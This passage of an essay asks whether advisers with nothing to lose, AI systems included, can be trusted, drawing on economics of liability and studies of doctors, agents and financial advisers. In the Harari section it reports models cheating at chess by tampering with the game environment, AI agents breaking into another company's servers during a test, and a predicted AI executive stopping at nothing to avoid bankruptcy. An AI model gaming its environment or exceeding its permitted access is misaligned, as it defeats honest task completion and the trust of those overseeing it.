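# Liability and shared stakes: trusting advisers who lose nothing when they are wrong

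## Why clients care what an adviser stands to lose

An adviser is a person, firm or AI system that recommends a course of action to a client, who acts on it and bears the results. Familiar advisers such as doctors, lawyers, accountants and financial planners all work under some threat. A patient can sue, a licensing board can withdraw the right to practise, and customers can go elsewhere. An adviser's stake is whatever the adviser loses when the advice turns out badly or was given carelessly. Stakes are part of the reason people agree to surgery even when they cannot follow the surgeon's reasoning.

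Many people now ask AI systems the questions they once saved for these professionals. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an essay on whether money could discipline AI systems, puts the number of people who use such systems for any purpose at close to a billion. Neither figure measures how many users followed the advice they got, and OpenAI's count includes everything from insurance paperwork to chest pain. But even a small fraction of 40 million is a lot of patients, and the system they are consulting has no licence, savings or career to lose.

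### Advice the client cannot check

A client pays an adviser for knowing more than the client does, and the same gap in knowledge makes the advice hard to check. A patient whose dentist recommends a crown on a painless molar may never find out whether the advice was good. The tooth does not hurt afterwards, but it did not hurt before either, and nobody will see how it would have fared without the crown. Economists call this kind of service a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot fully judge its quality even after receiving it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973.

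The quality of advice is hard to judge from its results, because much of the result can depend on luck. Most back pain eases within weeks whatever the doctor recommends, a fund picked at random makes money in a rising market, and an excellent lawyer loses a hopeless case. The client also never sees what would have happened with different advice. A woman who settles her claim for $40,000 on her lawyer's advice does not learn what a jury would have awarded. How soon advice can be checked also varies a lot. Anyone can check a weather forecast the next morning, but a tax return may look fine until an audit three years later, and a pension plan can take decades to go wrong.

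An adviser has less reason to be careful when the client cannot check the work. Economists use the term "moral hazard" for taking less care because someone else bears the loss, as when a driver buys full damage cover on a hire car and then squeezes it into parking spaces he would never try with his own. Advisers are in that position from the start, because the client's money or body is at risk. To be careful, an adviser might have to spend another hour with the file, call a specialist or give up a commission, while most of the benefit goes to the client. In an ordinary market the client would pay extra for careful advice, but a client who cannot tell it from careless advice has no reason to do so.

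Clients' inability to judge quality also affects which advisers stay in business. Suppose that half the tax preparers in a town are careful and save each client $500, while the other half are careless and save each client $100. Clients cannot tell which is which, so they will pay at most the average, $300. If a careful return takes $350 worth of the preparer's time, careful preparers lose at least $50 on each one and leave the trade. Clients who realise this will then pay no more than $100, and only careless work remains. Careful returns were worth $150 more to clients than they cost to produce, and that gain is lost even though nobody lied. This process, in which poor providers crowd out good ones because buyers cannot tell them apart, is called adverse selection. George Akerlof worked out its logic in 1970 for used cars.

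An adviser's stake gives the client something to go on besides the advice itself. A dental patient may be unable to judge whether she needs a crown, but she may know that her dentist would lose a lot by recommending crowns that nobody needed. This helps her only if someone can eventually recognise the bad advice. Often that has to be someone else, such as another dentist giving a second opinion, an expert witness, a disciplinary panel or an auditor. Her protection therefore depends on the chance of detection as well as the size of the loss, and both can be small.

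### What a human professional can lose

Different people can impose different losses on an adviser. A court can order a doctor to pay damages, though an insurer usually pays them. A licensing board can suspend the doctor or strike her off. Her employer can dismiss her, and patients and colleagues who hear about the case can stop sending her work. For fraud or criminal negligence, a prosecutor can seek a prison sentence. An adviser can suffer some of these losses without the others. For example, a financial adviser who quietly settles a complaint may lose some money but keep the licence, the job and most of the clients.

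People who run companies face similar consequences. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that directors in England are personally liable for wrongful trading, which roughly means carrying on business after they should have seen that insolvency was unavoidable. Executives also face prosecution and disqualification.

A client who sues can rely on different kinds of claim. In negligence, the client has to show that the adviser fell short of a required standard of care and that this caused the harm. For a professional, the standard is usually that of a competent member of the profession. Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Many legal systems apply this rule to the maker of a kettle that explodes. Fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in the client's interest, so an adviser can breach it by taking a secret commission, even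 on a sensible recommendation. The adviser may then have to hand over the commission even if the client lost nothing.

Some advisers also share the client's outcome directly, as when a financial planner keeps her own savings in the fund she recommends. Most do not; a surgeon, for example, does not undergo the operation he recommends. But a human adviser whose client dies may well meet the widow at the funeral, or at least lose sleep over the case, and many clients count on that too, although no court enforces it.

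### What an AI system can lose

Pearson writes that AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, cannot legally hold assets, so "there is nothing to threaten". This is because they lack legal personhood. In a statement read out in HITRECORD's video *Should AI Have Legal Personhood?*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari explains this as the status that allows an entity to own property, open bank accounts, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Companies have this status, and English courts settled in 1897, in *Salomon v Salomon*, that a company is a person separate from its members.

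AI systems are not legal persons, and legislators in some places want to keep it that way. Trowers & Hamlins find no proposal before Parliament to change English law on this point. Ohio's House Bill 469 would provide that "[n]o AI system shall be granted the status of person", according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*. An AI Frontiers article drawing on an August 2026 workshop treats a right for AI systems to sue and be sued as a future possibility. For now, a client who follows an AI system's bad advice can sue only people and companies.

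The table compares the losses open to each party.

| Possible loss | Human professional | AI system | Companies behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Damages, though an insurer often pays | Owns none | Damages, legal costs, lost sales |
| Licence | A board can suspend or withdraw it | Holds none of its own | Only where the business needs one |
| Work | Dismissal | Its developer can retire it, for any reason | Contracts and customers |
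| Reputation | Follows the person between jobs | Attaches mostly to a product name | Can affect every product sold under the brand |
| Liberty | Prison, for crimes | No body to imprison | Executives risk prison for their own crimes |

Retiring an AI model differs from firing a human adviser because developers retire models mainly when a better one is ready, whether the old model's advice was good or bad. The same model can also advise thousands of people at once, and it is not obvious which of those conversations would count as the adviser who deserved a penalty. Pearson describes an agent as a short program that calls a language model repeatedly. One such program can call several models, and several programs can call the same model with different memories and instructions. A doctor who missed a tumour is still the same person after moving to another hospital, but with an AI system there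 may be no link between what gave the advice and what would suffer for it unless someone builds one.

The system does not experience the client's outcome either. A user asks about a mole and reads the answer, and usually nobody reports what the biopsy found. Developers can train a later version on cases that went badly, which may well improve the advice, but the system bears no loss, just as a textbook bears none when its second edition corrects a wrong dose.

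That leaves the developer, which is the company that trains the model, and the deployer, which is the company or professional that puts it to use with clients. Both have money and customers to lose. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Pearson observes that OpenAI would be the clear target if Hugging Face wanted to sue, because OpenAI had both made the agents and set them to work. A pass-through stake is a loss that falls on the developer or deployer when an AI system's advice does harm. Some AI companies already face lawsuits over what their systems told users. So a company can lose something when a chatbot gives bad advice, but it may never have seen the conversation, and one bad answer among millions may cost it very little.

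### Harari's objection

The best-known recent statement of the worry concerns AI systems that run companies. On 7 June 2026 Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, proposed in the *Financial Times* a new legal category, the non-human corporation. AI agents would operate these companies, which would have limited liability and could own assets, hire staff and go to court. Human shareholders would be optional. Harari answered in the same newspaper.

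Harari's reply rests on a claim about what makes human executives behave. *Se l'intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende* (Harari, 2026), the Italian translation of his column, argues that a chief executive has a double nature. She wants the company to prosper and fears its bankruptcy, but she cares even more about her own freedom and happiness, and ten years in prison frightens her. Prison is irrelevant to an AI system. *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (The Irish Times, 2026), which preserves some of his English wording, says that an AI chief executive would be purely corporate and that "it is unclear what kind of sanctions could keep it in check". Harari argues that bankruptcy would amount to death for such an executive, and he expects that the AI would stop at nothing to escape it.

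Pearson paraphrases Harari as asking what anyone could do to an entity with "neither money to lose nor a body to incarcerate". That fairly describes today's AI adviser, but it is broader than the column's argument. Milei's corporations would have money, and Harari worries that they would care about it too much, with no personal fear to restrain them.

Milei answered that prison is only one deterrent among several. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* reports his argument that states already punish companies with fines, confiscation and dissolution, and that the same threats could work on an AI agent if it values its own survival or resources. In the text published by his office, the Presidencia de la Nación, he also sees a tension between Harari's complaint that nobody can punish an AI system and Harari's prediction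 of how it would behave when faced with bankruptcy. He would rather have a claim on the assets of an AI that cheated him than no protection at all.

The tension is less serious than Milei suggests. The threat of losing everything it owns deters a company while it is solvent. Once it is about to lose everything anyway, a further fine is no deterrent, and a reckless gamble or fraud may look like the only way out. A human executive would still face the threat of prison at that point, which an AI executive would not. Harari can therefore hold both that bankruptcy matters to an AI-run company and that it is a poor restraint when restraint matters most.

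Neither man has shown that an AI system would try to avoid losing its assets, and Milei's argument is conditional on this point. Harari cites work by Palisade Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, in which models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek often cheated at chess by tampering with the game's environment when they were losing to a strong chess program. This is evidence that some models will break rules to reach a goal somebody has set them, but not evidence about whether they would fear bankruptcy.

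An AI system has no body to imprison, but for advice this probably matters less than the exchange suggests. Prison matters for fraud, but few doctors or financial planners are jailed for a bad recommendation, and clients do not usually choose an adviser with prison in mind. The everyday pressure on human advisers comes from the risk of losing money, a licence or their reputation. An AI system has none of these to lose either, except through a company.

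Harari had raised a more practical point for clients in May, when Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* interviewed him for *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (2026). Klein suggested that companies had been treated as persons partly to make them accountable, and that the same might go for AI systems. Harari replied that AI companies are pushing for AI personhood because they have an interest in escaping liability. His evidence was thin. He pointed to bots on social media, for which, he said, almost nobody is liable, and named no company that had asked for legal personhood. But the incentive he describes is real enough. If an AI system were the only party responsible for its own advice, a client with a good claim for $200,000 might have to sue an agent with $500 in its account, while the company that built it owed her nothing.

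## What a stake is supposed to do

A client with a $200,000 claim needs someone who can pay it, but she would rather have had good advice. Besides compensation, people want an adviser's stake to make advisers careful, keep bad ones out of the business, show which advisers are confident and share the risk fairly. A stake can do some of these jobs well and still do others badly.

### Five separate jobs

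A surveyor who may have to pay for a missed crack has a reason to climb into the loft. The same threat can also affect who becomes a surveyor, because people who expect to cut corners have more to fear from lawsuits. In *The Politician and the Judge*, the economists Maskin and Tirole use a model of elected officials to separate these effects on care and selection. An election gives an official with bad aims a reason to behave well, and it gives voters a chance to replace her. But more care can mean less selection, because if she behaves perfectly until election day, voters learn nothing about her aims and keep her.

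A stake can also carry information. A roofer who offers a ten-year guarantee without being asked shows the customer that he expects the roof to last.

A stake can provide fairness without compensation, or the reverse, though the two are easy to confuse because in both cases the adviser seems to be the one who should bear the loss. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, recall that the code of Hammurabi, a Babylonian king, prescribed death for a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner. This gave builders a strong reason to take care and put builder and owner at similar risk, but it did not compensate the owner's family. Malpractice insurance compensates the patient, but the doctor may lose little.

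### When a stake makes an adviser careful

Suppose a tax adviser can spend $200 worth of her time on a check that cuts the chance of a $50,000 error from 4% to 1%. The check saves her client 0.03 × $50,000 = $1,500 on average, so it is well worth doing. But the client cannot see whether she did it. If she never has to pay for errors, she is $200 better off skipping it.

Let q be the probability that she has to pay for an error in full if one occurs. The check now lowers her own expected payments too, and (if she cares only about money) she makes it only when

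0.03 × q × 50,000 > 200.

So q must exceed 200/1,500, or about 13%. At 10% the check saves her $150 on average, so she skips it, while at 20% it saves her $300, so she does it. Liability also gives her less reason to check if she can't pay the full damages. If she had only $5,000 to her name, the check would save her at most $150, and she would skip it even if she were certain to be sued.

The same calculation applies to bad faith. If she can earn a $1,000 commission by recommending a pension that leaves the client $20,000 worse off, she will turn down the commission when q × $20,000 exceeds $1,000, that is, when q is above 5%.

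A stake can correct carelessness and bad faith, but it cannot supply missing knowledge. Suppose a tax rule changed last spring and she has not heard about it. Rereading the return will not reveal the mistake, so the check is useless to her whatever the value of q. Overconfidence causes a similar problem, because she decides by what she believes the check will achieve. If she thinks it would cut her chance of error from 1% to 0.5%, she expects to save only q × $250, and the check seems worthwhile only if q is above 80%. A large stake might persuade her to take a course or turn the client away, but only if she suspects that there is something she does not know. Experiments on stakes and accuracy are needed to show how many errors come from carelessness, bad faith and missing knowledge.

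### Cheap talk and costly signals

An adviser can always tell a client that she has checked her advice. Economists call such a statement cheap talk when it takes no money or effort to make, does not bind the speaker and cannot be verified. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a better-informed speaker wants something slightly different from the listener, he reveals only which of several ranges contains the truth.

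A homeowner needs repairs that could cost anything from nothing to $100,000, and she considers every figure equally likely. Her builder knows the right figure but wants her to spend $10,000 more. If she believed any exact number he gave her, he would add $10,000 to it. He can still tell her credibly whether the job is "small", meaning under $30,000, or "large". She then budgets for the middle of the range, $15,000 or $65,000. When the right figure is exactly $30,000, he wants her to spend $40,000, which is equally far from both budgets. For any other figure, the honest answer brings her budget closer to what he wants. This assumes that each person's loss from a wrong budget grows with the square of its distance from the figure they prefer. The builder could credibly distinguish seven sizes of job if he wanted only $1,000 extra, but she could learn nothing from what he said if he wanted $25,000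 extra.

An adviser with nothing to lose can still be informative if she wants what the client wants. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes: speakers who share the listener's interests can reveal everything they know, while speakers whose interests are completely opposed to the listener's can convey nothing. The difficulty for the client is finding out whether the adviser shares his interests.

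A costly signal can help clients tell better advisers from worse ones. Suppose one adviser makes a $50,000 error in 1% of cases and another in 4%, however hard they try, and each can offer to refund the whole loss. The guarantee costs the better adviser an average of $500 per client and the worse one $2,000. If clients will pay $1,000 extra for it, the better adviser gains by offering it and the worse one loses. The guarantee separates the two because it costs the better adviser less, not simply because it is expensive. However, it reveals what advisers believe about themselves, so an incompetent adviser who thinks his error rate is 1% will offer it too.

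*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from statements that nobody can verify to statements that can be withheld but not falsified. Most real advice falls between the two. Liability for false statements moves advice away from the unverifiable end, because an adviser who lies then risks a penalty.

Clients may not look for such signals. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbots, which had nothing to lose, as more trustworthy, more convincing and more sycophantic than the human advisers, although their donations did not differ. No licence is at risk when someone advises on a donation, so the study does not show that people would ignore a real stake.

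### The argument of Taleb and Sandis

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, and the philosopher Constantine Sandis make the best-known case for requiring stakes. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People who take or recommend risks on behalf of others often keep the gains when things go well and escape the losses when things go badly.
2. They know more about the risks than the people who bear them. A builder can cut corners in the foundations, where an inspector is least likely to look.
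3. In fields such as finance, rare and very large losses account for most of the harm.
4. A record of past results does not reveal these risks, because many good years can go by before the loss arrives.
5. Exposure to the loss gives people a reason to stop hiding risks, and it eventually removes those who take bad risks without knowing it.

They conclude that anyone whose actions might harm others should be exposed to some damage too. It need not be the same kind of damage the client suffers. For example, they count the future earnings a surgeon loses after a visible mistake. They call the rule necessary, though perhaps not sufficient.

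Simple algebra supports the claim about hidden losses. Suppose a fund manager receives 20% of each year's profit, pays nothing towards losses and is dismissed after the first bad year. If each year is good with probability F, he can expect F/(1 − F) good years before the bad one. He can choose between two funds. The first gains $10 million in 80% of years and loses $10 million in the rest, so it makes $6 million a year on average. He can expect four good years and $8 million in fees. The second gains $10 million in 95% of years and loses $250 million in the rest, so it loses $3 million a year on average, but he can expect 19 good years and $38 million in fees. He can therefore expect to earn nearly five times as much from the fund that loses his investors money on average, and his record will look better too until the crash.

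The claim that stakes remove bad risk-takers matters most for ignorant ones, because they can be removed without anyone knowing that they are ignorant. Taleb and Sandis compare an unskilled forecaster who bets his own money, and eventually goes bankrupt, with a bad driver who eventually crashes and can no longer kill other people. They expect exposure to losses to deter people who deliberately hide risks in the short term, but to remove honest fools only in the long term.

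Losses may take too long to weed out bad advisers. An adviser whose recommendations carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year has a 74% chance of getting through a 30-year career without one. The argument for stakes is about losses this rare. When the catastrophe comes, it hurts the clients too, and it can ruin a careful adviser who was unlucky. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, makes the related point that trading records can hide the risk of extreme losses, so survival in the market is weaker evidence than it seems.

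The word "necessary" is also too strong. The fund manager behaves badly because he gets a large share of the gains and bears none of the losses. Making him share the losses would help, but so would paying him a flat salary. Taleb and Sandis also acknowledge research on overconfident chief executives, who invest heavily in their own companies and may take more risk as a result.

### Why judges are immune and referees may not bet

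Some people whose judgment matters a great deal are deliberately shielded from its consequences. In 1961, police in Jackson, Mississippi, arrested Black and white clergymen who had tried to use a segregated waiting room at a bus terminal. A local judge gave them the maximum sentence of four months in jail and a $200 fine. After the convictions did not stand, the clergymen sued him. In *Pierson v. Ray* (1967), the US Supreme Court held that judges are immune from such suits, even when accused of malice or corruption.

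The Court reasoned that every case leaves somebody dissatisfied. A judge who feared lawsuits would have a reason to favour whichever side was more likely to sue, and Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that the result would be "intimidation" instead of fearless decisions. An appeal can correct the judge's errors without any loss to the judge. Justice William Douglas dissented. He thought the harm done by judges who knowingly violate people's rights far outweighed the speculative effect of liability on honest judges.

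Judicial immunity is broad. A judge loses it only for acts that are not judicial, such as a personnel decision, or for judicial acts in the clear absence of jurisdiction. Justia's *Judicial Immunity from Suit* gives the Court's example of a probate judge who holds a criminal trial. Immunity removes a stake that an angry litigant could use against judges, but they still have something to lose because, as EBSCO notes, they can be impeached.

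The argument from intimidation applies less directly to ordinary advisers, who do not face two opposing parties, but they do have to give people unwelcome news. Maskin and Tirole show what can go wrong when a stake depends on approval. In their model, an official knows which of two policies is better, while voters only lean towards one. If she badly wants to keep her job, and voters will not learn who was right before the election, she always chooses the popular policy and her expertise goes unused. She also has less reason to pay for research, since acting on the findings could get her voted out.

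This is the reverse of the tax adviser's case, in which a stake made the check worthwhile. The tax adviser loses money when the return is wrong, whereas the official loses her job when voters dislike her decision. But the official in the model chooses the better policy if voters are likely enough to discover the truth in time. This may also explain why governments often leave evaluation to unelected bodies, since a monitor who had to please voters could pander too.

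A referee's bet is another kind of stake. FIFA, football's world governing body, bans referees from betting on football and from holding any financial interest in such betting. Vanguard's *Turkish football suspends 149 referees accused of betting* (2025) reports that Turkey's football federation investigated 571 referees and found that 371 had betting accounts and 152 of those were actively betting. One had placed 18,227 bets. The federation did not say whether any had bet on matches they refereed. By October 2026 its inquiry had extended to club officials, and CNA's *Turkey suspends 448 club officials in betting probe* reports that the Trabzonspor president was among those provisionally suspended.

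A referee who has bet $1,000 on the home side loses the money if the away side wins, however well he referees, so he has a reason to favor the home side. An adviser who shares the client's loss does badly only when the client does, so her only reason to prefer one recommendation to another is that it is better for the client. A referee who was fined for each wrong decision would be closer to the adviser's position.

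In practice, it is hard to separate a stake that makes advisers share their clients' losses from one that gives them an interest in a particular answer. Taleb and Sandis want forecasters to disclose what is in their portfolios instead of what they think. An analyst who recommends stock she owns shares her clients' losses if she has to hold it as long as they do. If she can sell while they are buying, she has an interest in persuading them to buy. Liability can also bias advice. If patients can sue a doctor for missing a tumour, but rarely for ordering a needless scan, the doctor has a reason to order the scan.

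### Which jobs carry over to an AI adviser

Compensation carries over to AI systems most easily because it works no matter who pays. A developer, deployer or insurer could compensate an injured client even though the AI system owns nothing. The obstacle is legal, as *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) finds no clear and uniform way to assign responsibility when AI-generated advice harms a user. In the United States, claims over mental-health chatbots tend to rely on product liability, rules against misleading advertising and a patchwork of state laws.

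A stake can also produce care if it falls on a company that can improve the system, and the company can spread the cost of a fix over many conversations. If a developer spends $200,000 on a fix that does as much good as the tax adviser's check in each of 10,000 conversations, the fix costs $20 per conversation, and q needs to exceed only 1.3%. But the company has to lose money when the advice is bad. If its income depends mainly on whether users like the answers, it is in the position of the official before an election and may earn more from flattery than from accuracy. It is an open question whether the AI system itself would take more care to protect assets of its own.

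Selection can work without a stake. A regulator can take a bad driver off the road before he crashes, and a developer or deployer can test an AI system and withdraw it if it gives bad advice. Liability can give developers and deployers a reason to do this, and it can drive careless companies out of the market. It can also influence a person's decision to become an adviser, but an AI system does not make that decision.

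Signalling also applies to companies. A deployer that promises to refund losses from bad tax advice makes a costly claim about its product. The chatbot loses nothing by stating that it is 95% certain. Its statement may still be informative, as cheap talk can be, but the client needs some other reason to believe it.

The fairness argument for shared stakes applies only partly to AI advisers. Taleb and Sandis object to people who keep the benefits of a risk and pass on the harm. A company that collects subscriptions and disclaims all losses does this, and making it pay would answer the objection. The AI system itself collects nothing, so it isn't cheating anyone. But it can't share the client's risk either, and some philosophers think this changes what its advice is. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that a speaker can make assertions only if the people it deals with can sanction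 it, and that even language models trained to be correct don't meet this condition. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds such objections weighty but still takes seriously the view that chatbots can make assertions. Butlin and Viebahn also consider people who use an AI system to make assertions on their own behalf. If a doctor signs a letter that a chatbot drafted, the patient can hold the doctor to what the letter says.

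## Do advisers with something to lose advise better?

The tax adviser's calculation implies that a stake should improve advice when the adviser is careless or dishonest, but do little when she makes an honest mistake. Economists have tested parts of that prediction on students, estate agents, obstetricians, financial advisers and the heads of banks. Some found that stakes made a large difference, and others found almost no effect. Differences in what the advisers knew explain much of the disagreement.

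### Sellers who know what the customer needs

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) used a laboratory market to test what keeps expert sellers honest. The 936 students played 16 rounds for real money, in groups of four sellers and four customers. In each round, a customer had either a minor or a serious problem, with equal odds, and did not know which. The seller posted prices for a cheap treatment and an expensive one. If the customer agreed to trade, the seller learned which treatment the customer needed. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points to provide and the expensive one 6. A treatment that solved the problem was worth 10 points to the customer, and one that failed was worth nothing. Anyone who stayed out of the market got 1.6 points.

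Suppose the expensive treatment sells for 8 points and the customer's problem is serious. An honest seller earns 2 points. A seller who charges 8 but provides the cheap treatment earns 6, and the customer loses 8.

The researchers tried four safeguards in every combination. Under liability, sellers could not provide the cheap treatment for a serious problem. Under verifiability, they could charge only for the treatment they had provided. Reputation let customers recognise sellers they had met before, and competition let them choose among all four sellers. The table gives the results for each safeguard on its own. The last column is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved.

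| Safeguard | Customers who traded | Serious cases in which sellers undertreated | Gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 84% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |

Liability made by far the largest difference. Customers paid an average of 7.77 points with liability and 7.08 without any safeguard, but they also earned 2.12 points a round instead of 1.00. Without a safeguard, they earned less than the 1.6 points they would have received by not trading. Verifiability had almost no effect, although standard theory had predicted that it would work as well as liability.

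Reputation and competition both failed, even though they gave sellers something to lose. Reputation brought sellers more trade and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%, but sellers undertreated about as often as before. Customers could remember only their own experience, so a seller who cheated one of them kept a good reputation with the other three. Competition pushed the average price of the expensive treatment in completed trades down to 5.73 points. Sellers paid 6 points to provide it, so at that price an honest seller lost money on every serious case.

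"Liability" in this experiment made it impossible for sellers to undertreat, whereas a real seller can undertreat and risk a lawsuit. The experiment's rule is equivalent to a 100% chance of having to pay in the tax adviser's calculation. The sellers also always knew the right treatment, so none of them could be honestly mistaken. Dulleck and colleagues point out that diagnosis is rarely perfect outside the laboratory, and that liability can then encourage overtreatment.

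Some sellers needed no safeguard. With nothing to stop them cheating, 27% provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

### Estate agents and obstetricians

Outside the laboratory, researchers can look for the effect of a stake by watching what advisers do when the money is their own. Estate agents, for example, sometimes sell their own homes. Suppose an agent keeps 1.5% of the price when she sells a client's home. If she holds out and gets another $10,000, the client gains nearly all of it and she gains $150, which may not be worth two more weekends of viewings. She therefore has a reason to tell the client to accept the first decent offer, but no such reason to accept it herself when the house is hers.

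In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2008) found that homes owned by real estate agents sold for 3.7% more than other homes and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after controlling for observable characteristics. On a $300,000 house, that is about $11,000. An agent knows the same market whoever owns the house, so the comparison seems to isolate the effect of the agent's stake in the price.

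The higher prices that real estate agents get for their own homes show the effect of having a stake only if those homes are like their clients'. Agents may own nicer homes, or know which repairs buyers will pay for. Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, used the wording of listings to capture features that the usual data leave out. Their earlier version, *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?* (2018), reports that agents in Phoenix and Atlanta appeared to sell their own homes for 3% to 4% more, much as Levitt and Syverson had found, but that the premium disappeared once the researchers took the text into account. This seriously weakens the best-known evidence that a stake improves an adviser's work.

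Newer research still gives reasons to worry about agents' incentives. *Et Tu, Agent?* (Barry, Fried and Hatfield, 2025) reports nationwide US evidence that buyers' agents steer clients away from homes that offer those agents a low commission. A Federal Reserve paper, whose abstract appears in The Real Deal's *Fed paper says private listings screw over the elderly* (2026), finds that older sellers earn lower returns on their homes than younger ones. Older sellers more often use "pocket listings", which agents keep off the shared database of homes for sale. Their homes also tend to be in worse repair, which could account for part of the gap. But when reforms made private listings more transparent, pocket listings became less common and the gap narrowed. Agents therefore seem to put their fees ahead of their clients' interests, although the reforms that helped older sellers increased transparency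 rather than imposing a penalty on agents.

Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, used birth records from California and Texas to compare how obstetricians treat mothers who are doctors and similar mothers who are not, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. The mothers who were doctors were about 10% less likely to have a caesarean section and had better health outcomes. Only a quarter of the difference in caesarean rates arose because they chose different hospitals or obstetricians. The researchers also looked at hospitals owned by health maintenance organisations, which are insurers that provide care themselves and so have different financial incentives. Those incentives affected how obstetricians treated other mothers but had little effect on how they treated mothers who were doctors.

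This is mainly evidence about informed clients. The obstetrician has the same licence and faces the same courts whoever the patient is, but a patient with medical training can judge whether the reasons for surgery are good. She may also be more likely to recognise poor care afterwards and to sue or warn colleagues, which could raise the obstetrician's stake. The comparison cannot separate these two effects. It does suggest that obstetricians had the skill to perform fewer caesareans on other patients, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the higher rate among them.

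### Losing money on one's own advice

If conflicts of interest were the only problem with financial advice, advisers would invest their own savings more sensibly than their clients'. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) tested this with Canadian data in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*. According to CXO Advisory's *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance?*, the 2017 version of the paper covered 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients at two large firms from 1999 to 2013.

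The advisers typically invested their own money the way they told clients to. They traded often, bought what had recently gone up, preferred expensive, actively managed funds and held too few investments. Their net returns were −3% a year, similar to their clients'. Before fees, according to CXO Advisory, the advisers trailed a risk-adjusted benchmark by 0.68% a year, while clients beat it by 0.14%. High fees therefore seem to explain most of the poor net returns.

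An adviser with $200,000 in savings loses $6,000 a year at that rate. If he knew better, he could stop the loss in an afternoon by moving his money into a cheap index fund. Even a modest stake should have been enough to make him switch.

The simplest explanation for why advisers hold bad funds themselves is that they believe their own advice. Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers went on investing in the same way after they had left the industry and had no clients to impress. This counts against the more cynical explanation, that advisers hold these funds so they can tell clients "I own this one myself".

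*Costly Financial Advice* (2015), an earlier version of the research, reported some conflicts of interest, with advisers sometimes making trades that served only themselves. But most of the differences in what advisers earned from clients came from their differing beliefs about investing.

Asking an adviser what she would do with her own money is therefore an unreliable test, since these advisers could have answered truthfully and still cost the client 3% a year. At 3% a year on personal savings, the losses that Taleb and Sandis claim eventually remove honest fools would do so slowly, particularly if the adviser earns a living from commissions.

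Bank chief executives before the 2008 financial crisis had far more at risk. They made decisions for other people instead of advising them, but the argument for stakes also applies to them. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009) compared chief executives' incentives before the crisis with their banks' performance during it. Banks whose chiefs had interests closer to those of shareholders did no better than others, and there was some evidence that they did worse, in both share returns and return on equity. The chiefs did not sell down their holdings as the crisis approached, and they lost enormous sums. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that they had hedged their holdings.

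People who expect a crash usually sell, so this looks like another case of sincere error. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) dispute that reading and set out the opposite hypothesis, that pay programmes led bank executives to take excessive risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders. A large loss in 2008 does not settle the matter, because the relevant figure is an executive's total gain or loss over the years. An executive who had collected $100 million in bonuses and share sales during the boom, and then lost $60 million in the crash, would still have been $40 million ahead.

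Owning shares in a bank also doesn't reliably give a chief executive a reason to be prudent, because shareholders can lose only what they put in. Suppose shareholders have put $500 million into a bank, and lenders and depositors have supplied the rest of its money. The bank makes a bet with an even chance of gaining or losing $1 billion, which is worth nothing on average. Shareholders gain $1 billion if the bet succeeds but lose only $500 million if it fails, because someone else absorbs the rest of the loss. A chief executive who thinks like a shareholder should take that bet. Poor results at banks whose chief executives' interests were closely aligned with shareholders' could therefore reflect either a mistake about the housing market or a gamble that made sense for shareholders beforehand, so the study is weaker evidence of sincere error than the Canadian one.

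### What extra effort can fix

The Canadian research shows that people kept making mistakes at their own expense, but it does not show whether a larger stake would have changed this. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first answered questions for a flat payment. The researchers then randomly assigned students to either a normal bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer or one of about $130, more than a typical participant's monthly income.

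People are known to get these questions wrong. In one, 1% of women who attend a screening have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Participants had to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive, but so do about 95 of the other 990. The answer is therefore 8 out of 103, or roughly 8%. Most participants guessed far too high because they ignored how rare the disease is.

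Other questions had a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, although it costs 5. In a third kind of question, participants had to say which cards they needed to turn over to check whether a rule holds. The table shows the approximate share of correct answers at each level of bonus.

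| Type of question | $1.30 bonus | $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Tempting wrong answer | 38% | 48% |
| Rare conditions, in percentages | 11% | 8% |
| Rare conditions, in numbers of people | 25% | 33% |
| Card rule, abstract | 19% | 14% |
| Card rule, about drinking age | 59% | 62% |

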